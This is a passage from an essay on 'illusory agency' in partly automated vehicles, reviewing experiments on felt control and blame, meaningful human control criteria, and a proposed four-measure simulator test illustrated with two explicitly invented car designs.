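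The flash raised participants' ratings by only 0.26 and 0.44 points. But ratings were only about 1.0 and 1.4 points lower under automation than when the key worked, so the flash offset roughly a quarter to a third of the difference.

In a third experiment, 24 people always controlled the circle and knew it. The flash made no difference, even when a half-second delay in the brake lowered their sense of control from about 6.4 to 4.1. The illusion therefore seems to depend on people knowing that the automation might be in control, which any driver of a partly automated car knows.

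The flash increased felt control most among the participants who had lost the most of it to automation (r = 0.43). Nakashima and Kumada suggest that such feedback might suit people who feel left out of the task. However, they used the same ratings from trials without a flash to calculate both the loss and the gain. Anyone whose ratings happened to be low in those trials would show a large loss and a large gain, so part of the correlation may be an artefact.

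A car could use the same effect. Suppose a driver turns the wheel slightly to the left while lane centring is on. The software discards the input, but the picture of the car on the display leans left and the motor's artificial hum deepens. If the result carries over to driving, the driver will feel more in control of the car's path without having any more influence over it. They may not discover this until they need to steer round an obstacle.

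The experiment doesn't show that this would work in a car. Participants had to press a key in every trial, and Nakashima and Kumada doubt that the effect would help people who only watch. They also warn that a false sense of control could make users careless, and that designers who create it may be deceiving users. Designers could avoid this deception by having the car produce the lean and hum only when the driver's steering changes its path.

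Some evidence supports the worry about carelessness. Chen and Zhang describe two earlier balloon experiments in which researchers varied only how soon feedback appeared. People took more risks when it appeared at once, and in one experiment this happened even though they hadn't noticed the delay. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. Neither example involves a vehicle, but in both, people took more risk without having more control over the outcome.

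### The argument about blame

Critics can also object that illusory agency is unfair to users, even if it doesn't make them careless. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who feel in control of a vehicle are more willing to accept responsibility for what it does.
2. Some of these people lack effective control, because they could not reasonably have prevented the harm.
3. When users accept responsibility, less blame falls on those who designed, sold and approved the vehicle.
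4. It is unfair to blame people for harm they could not reasonably have prevented.
5. Therefore, a design that raises felt control without providing effective control unfairly moves blame onto its users.

**Accepting responsibility.** Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action in each emergency. Depending on the group, software left six, four, two or one of the six actions available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

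Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice, and they warn designers against offering "pseudo-choices" that only look meaningful. The last emergency in their experiment offered a pseudo-choice, and participants with two useless options still felt responsible. They couldn't have known that the options were useless, and their earlier choices had mattered. The experiment varied choice rather than felt control, so it supports the first premise only indirectly.

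Users can have working controls and still lack effective control. The Lion Air pilots had switches that could stop MCAS, but they did not know that MCAS was causing the problem. Similarly, a driver may have a working steering wheel but too little time to use it.

**Moving the blame.** The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the human operator closest to a complex system's failure, who takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face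 charges. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The safety driver had reportedly been streaming a television programme, so she deserved some of the blame. Elish objects that the focus on her drew attention away from the people who had designed the system and given her a job that humans do badly.

Not every failure creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the fault, and that months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. Operators are therefore more likely to be blamed when they appear to have had a chance to intervene and when people assign blame quickly. A feature that makes a driver seem to be steering also makes it look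 more as if the driver could have intervened.

Reporters in China cite driver distraction much more often for crashes involving partly automated cars than for those involving other vehicles (28.7% against 9.8%), according to *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*. This may be because reporters readily blame the driver, but automation may also make drivers more distracted.

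Observers seem to blame drivers whether or not the drivers could have avoided the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people each read one of five versions of a crash. In every version, a car had driven itself well for a long time and then suddenly prompted its driver to take over, and the driver failed. Depending on the version, the driver had been watching the road, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

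On a 100-point scale, participants held the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. They recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them less. They assigned about as much blame to drivers whose minds had wandered as to those who had chosen to look at a screen. Most participants had little or no experience of driving such cars, and they were judging an imaginary crash.

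This weakens the third premise, because if people blame the driver anyway, felt control may add little. Felt control could still affect whether drivers defend themselves. Elish suggests that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A driver who felt in control might accept an insurer's first decision without asking for the car's data. No study described here has tested this, so the harm is plausible but unproven.

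### What meaningful human control requires

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They developed the conditions mainly for weapons, but other researchers have since applied them to cars.

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, software that learned to tell wolves from huskies gave good results because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that brakes for pedestrians only when they are on a crossing would also be responding to the wrong thing, though it might perform well for months.

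The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Someone who is present but only presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be ineffective if the system works much faster than a person can.

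The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar may have happened with BlueCruise, because Ford's engineers knew that it would ignore some stationary vehicles but the driver may not have known.

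The two philosophers also argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. Checking is harder when a system gives feedback for every input, whether or not the input works. With such feedback, a driver who tests the wheel with a small movement will feel a response even if the car is ignoring the input.

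*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes a scoring method for the tracing condition. Evaluators rate four things on a six-point scale: whether someone exercises operational control, how far a human is involved, how well that person understands the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility. The final result is the lowest of the four scores, so scores of 5, 4, 2 and 6 give a 2. A good understanding of moral responsibility therefore can't make up for a poor understanding of the system.

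One weakness of this method is that evaluators use the highest score anyone involved achieves on each of the four questions. Suppose an engineer scores 6 for understanding the system and 2 for accepting responsibility, while the driver scores 2 and 6. The method records 6 on both questions, although neither person did. Evaluators should therefore also score each person separately.

### Replies to the objection

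Defenders of designing for felt control can reply that an accurate sense of control helps people act. On ice, a driver feels the car stop responding to the wheel and slows down. Didion and colleagues cite work suggesting that people notice their sense of agency most when an action doesn't go as expected, so a sudden loss of it could serve as a warning. Designers who gave up on felt control would lose that warning. This reply justifies feedback that depends on what the user's input does, but not the lean and the hum.

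Some assistance also seems harmless when users don't notice it. Drivers in Wen and colleagues' braking experiment took some credit for braking that the car had started, but this doesn't seem to have wronged them. A designer can ask whether users would act differently if they knew about the help. Drivers who knew that the car had begun braking half a second early would still have braked. But Ueda and colleagues' participants, who felt in control when only a tenth of each movement reached the cursor, would have needed to know if the help was about to stop.

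A more ambitious reply is that felt control is itself evidence of meaningful control. In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) argues that people feel in control when a system does what they intend, which is close to what the tracking condition requires. On this view, a system may sometimes ignore an immediate command to serve a more important goal. For example, a car that prevents its driver from steering into a lorry is still following the driver's reasons, because the driver wants to arrive alive.

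That is a good argument against equating control with the share of inputs that get through. But the flash experiment shows that felt control isn't reliable evidence of tracking. The computer stopped the circle at equally random points with and without the flash, so the flash didn't make it serve participants' goals any better, yet they felt more in control with the flash. Tiebosch may be right that matching intentions supports felt control, but other things can raise it too.

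### Making users plainly passengers

The opposite remedy is to stop trying to make users feel in control and tell them that they are passengers. The car would need no supervision, and designers could remove the wheel and pedals or lock them while the car drives. Elish notes that Google's self-driving project moved in this direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human.

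This approach is honest, and it may make blame fairer. Beckers and colleagues cite studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the person inside could not override it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar principle by making the person in the driver's seat generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an approved self-driving feature is on. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that eleven Dutch driving examiners also urged that monitoring automation should not be a key part of a driver's job.

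However, Level 2 cars can't drive themselves, and the driver is the only person who might catch a failure. Calling drivers passengers would encourage them to stop watching. Treating pilots as passengers is also risky when an aircraft's automation still depends on them. For example, locking the King Air crew's controls would have left them unable to take over from Autoland.

People may also blame passengers. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people expected occupants of fully automated vehicles to foresee possible harm, and so held them partly responsible. Research on how people judge the machine is inconsistent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automation less than the human when both made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated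 drivers more.

When the user is a passenger, as in a Level 4 robotaxi, designers should make that plain and still provide a way to stop the car. At Level 2, they should make it plain that the user is the driver. Level 3 is harder because the user changes roles during the journey. In their review, Santoni de Sio and colleagues found a critical gap around this level between the skills drivers have and the skills they need. Manufacturers of Level 3 cars therefore have to make each change of role unmistakable and show that ordinary drivers can manage it.

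### A test with four measures

An evaluator can detect a false sense of control by measuring how much control users feel they have, alongside what they can do, what they know and how well they take over from the automation. The following procedure is for a Level 2 car in a simulator and needs 80 drivers for each design.

1. **Felt control.** Forty people drive for 20 uneventful minutes and then rate from 1 to 10 how much control they have over the car's path. The questionnaire by George and colleagues has a suitable statement. Drivers answer before anything goes wrong, because avoiding a crash could raise their ratings.
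2. **Success in taking over.** The same people drive on until the automation silently fails to detect a stationary car. The evaluator counts how many avoid it without leaving the road or hitting anything else. Each person faces only one failure, since they would expect the next one.
3. **Knowledge of who is in control.** Another 40 people drive the same route, and the simulator pauses three times without warning. Drivers say who is steering, who is controlling the speed, and what would happen if they turned the wheel. An answer counts only if all three parts are correct. A separate group is necessary because these questions could make drivers more alert.
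4. **Effect of inputs.** A motor turns the steering wheel with the same force and for the same time in every test, on a straight road with the automation on. The evaluator measures how far the car moves sideways in two seconds and whether this would clear an obstacle.

For an aircraft, the evaluator can replace the turn of the wheel with a standard pull on the stick, ask who is controlling pitch and engine power, and make a sensor fail. The two pilots should answer separately, because one may know something the other doesn't.

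### Two fictional designs

This example is invented. *Guide* has a steering wheel that resists gently, then yields to the driver. *Echo* has the leaning picture and the deepening hum, but its software discards most steering input until the driver presses a button to turn off the automation. The evaluator sets the thresholds before testing.

| Measure | Threshold | Guide | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
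| Average felt control | 6 out of 10 | 6.6 | **8.2** |
| Sideways movement from the standard turn | 1.8 metres, enough to clear the obstacle | 2.1 metres | 0.4 metres |
| Correct answers about who is in control | 80% | 102 of 120 (85%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| Drivers who avoided the stationary car | 80% | 34 of 40 (85%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

Echo would beat Guide in a customer survey, but it scores well only on how much control drivers feel they have. The same turn of the steering wheel moves either car 2.5 metres when the automation is off. When it is on, the driver keeps 84% of that effect in Guide and 16% in Echo.

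The evaluator compares each driver's rating of felt control with what happened to that driver, because averages can't show whether the drivers who felt in control were the ones who crashed. A rating of 7 or more counts as high felt control.

| | Guide | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| High felt control, avoided the car | 23 | 10 |
| **High felt control, hit the car** | **3** | **22** |
| Lower felt control, avoided the car | 11 | 4 |
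| Lower felt control, hit the car | 3 | 4 |

More than half of Echo's drivers felt in control and then crashed. This is the most useful figure for detecting illusory agency, because it counts people whose sense of control misled them before a crash. It is imperfect, since a driver can have full control and still react too late, as Guide's three such drivers probably did.

Guide hasn't clearly passed either. With only 40 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for its 85% success rate runs from about 71% to 93%, so the true rate could be below the 80% threshold. If the success rate stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 250 drivers to rule that out. Echo clearly fails, because its whole interval, from about 22% to 50%, is below the threshold. Even 80% might be too low if the automation often misses stationary cars.

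The evaluator then tests Echo on new drivers with the lean and the hum switched off.

| Measure | Echo | Echo without the lean and the hum |
|---|---|---|
| Average felt control | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Sideways movement from the standard turn | 0.4 metres | 0.4 metres |
| Correct answers about who is in control | 48 of 120 (40%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| Drivers who avoided the stationary car | 14 of 40 (35%) | 17 of 40 (43%) |

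The lean and the hum had raised felt control by 1.7 points without making the steering more effective. The difference in avoided crashes is too small to show that they made drivers worse at taking over, but they clearly didn't solve the problem. Removing them brings drivers' sense of control closer to the control they have, but Echo is still unsafe. Its designers need to let the driver's steering take effect, restore the lean and the hum only for inputs that change the car's path, and repeat all four tests.
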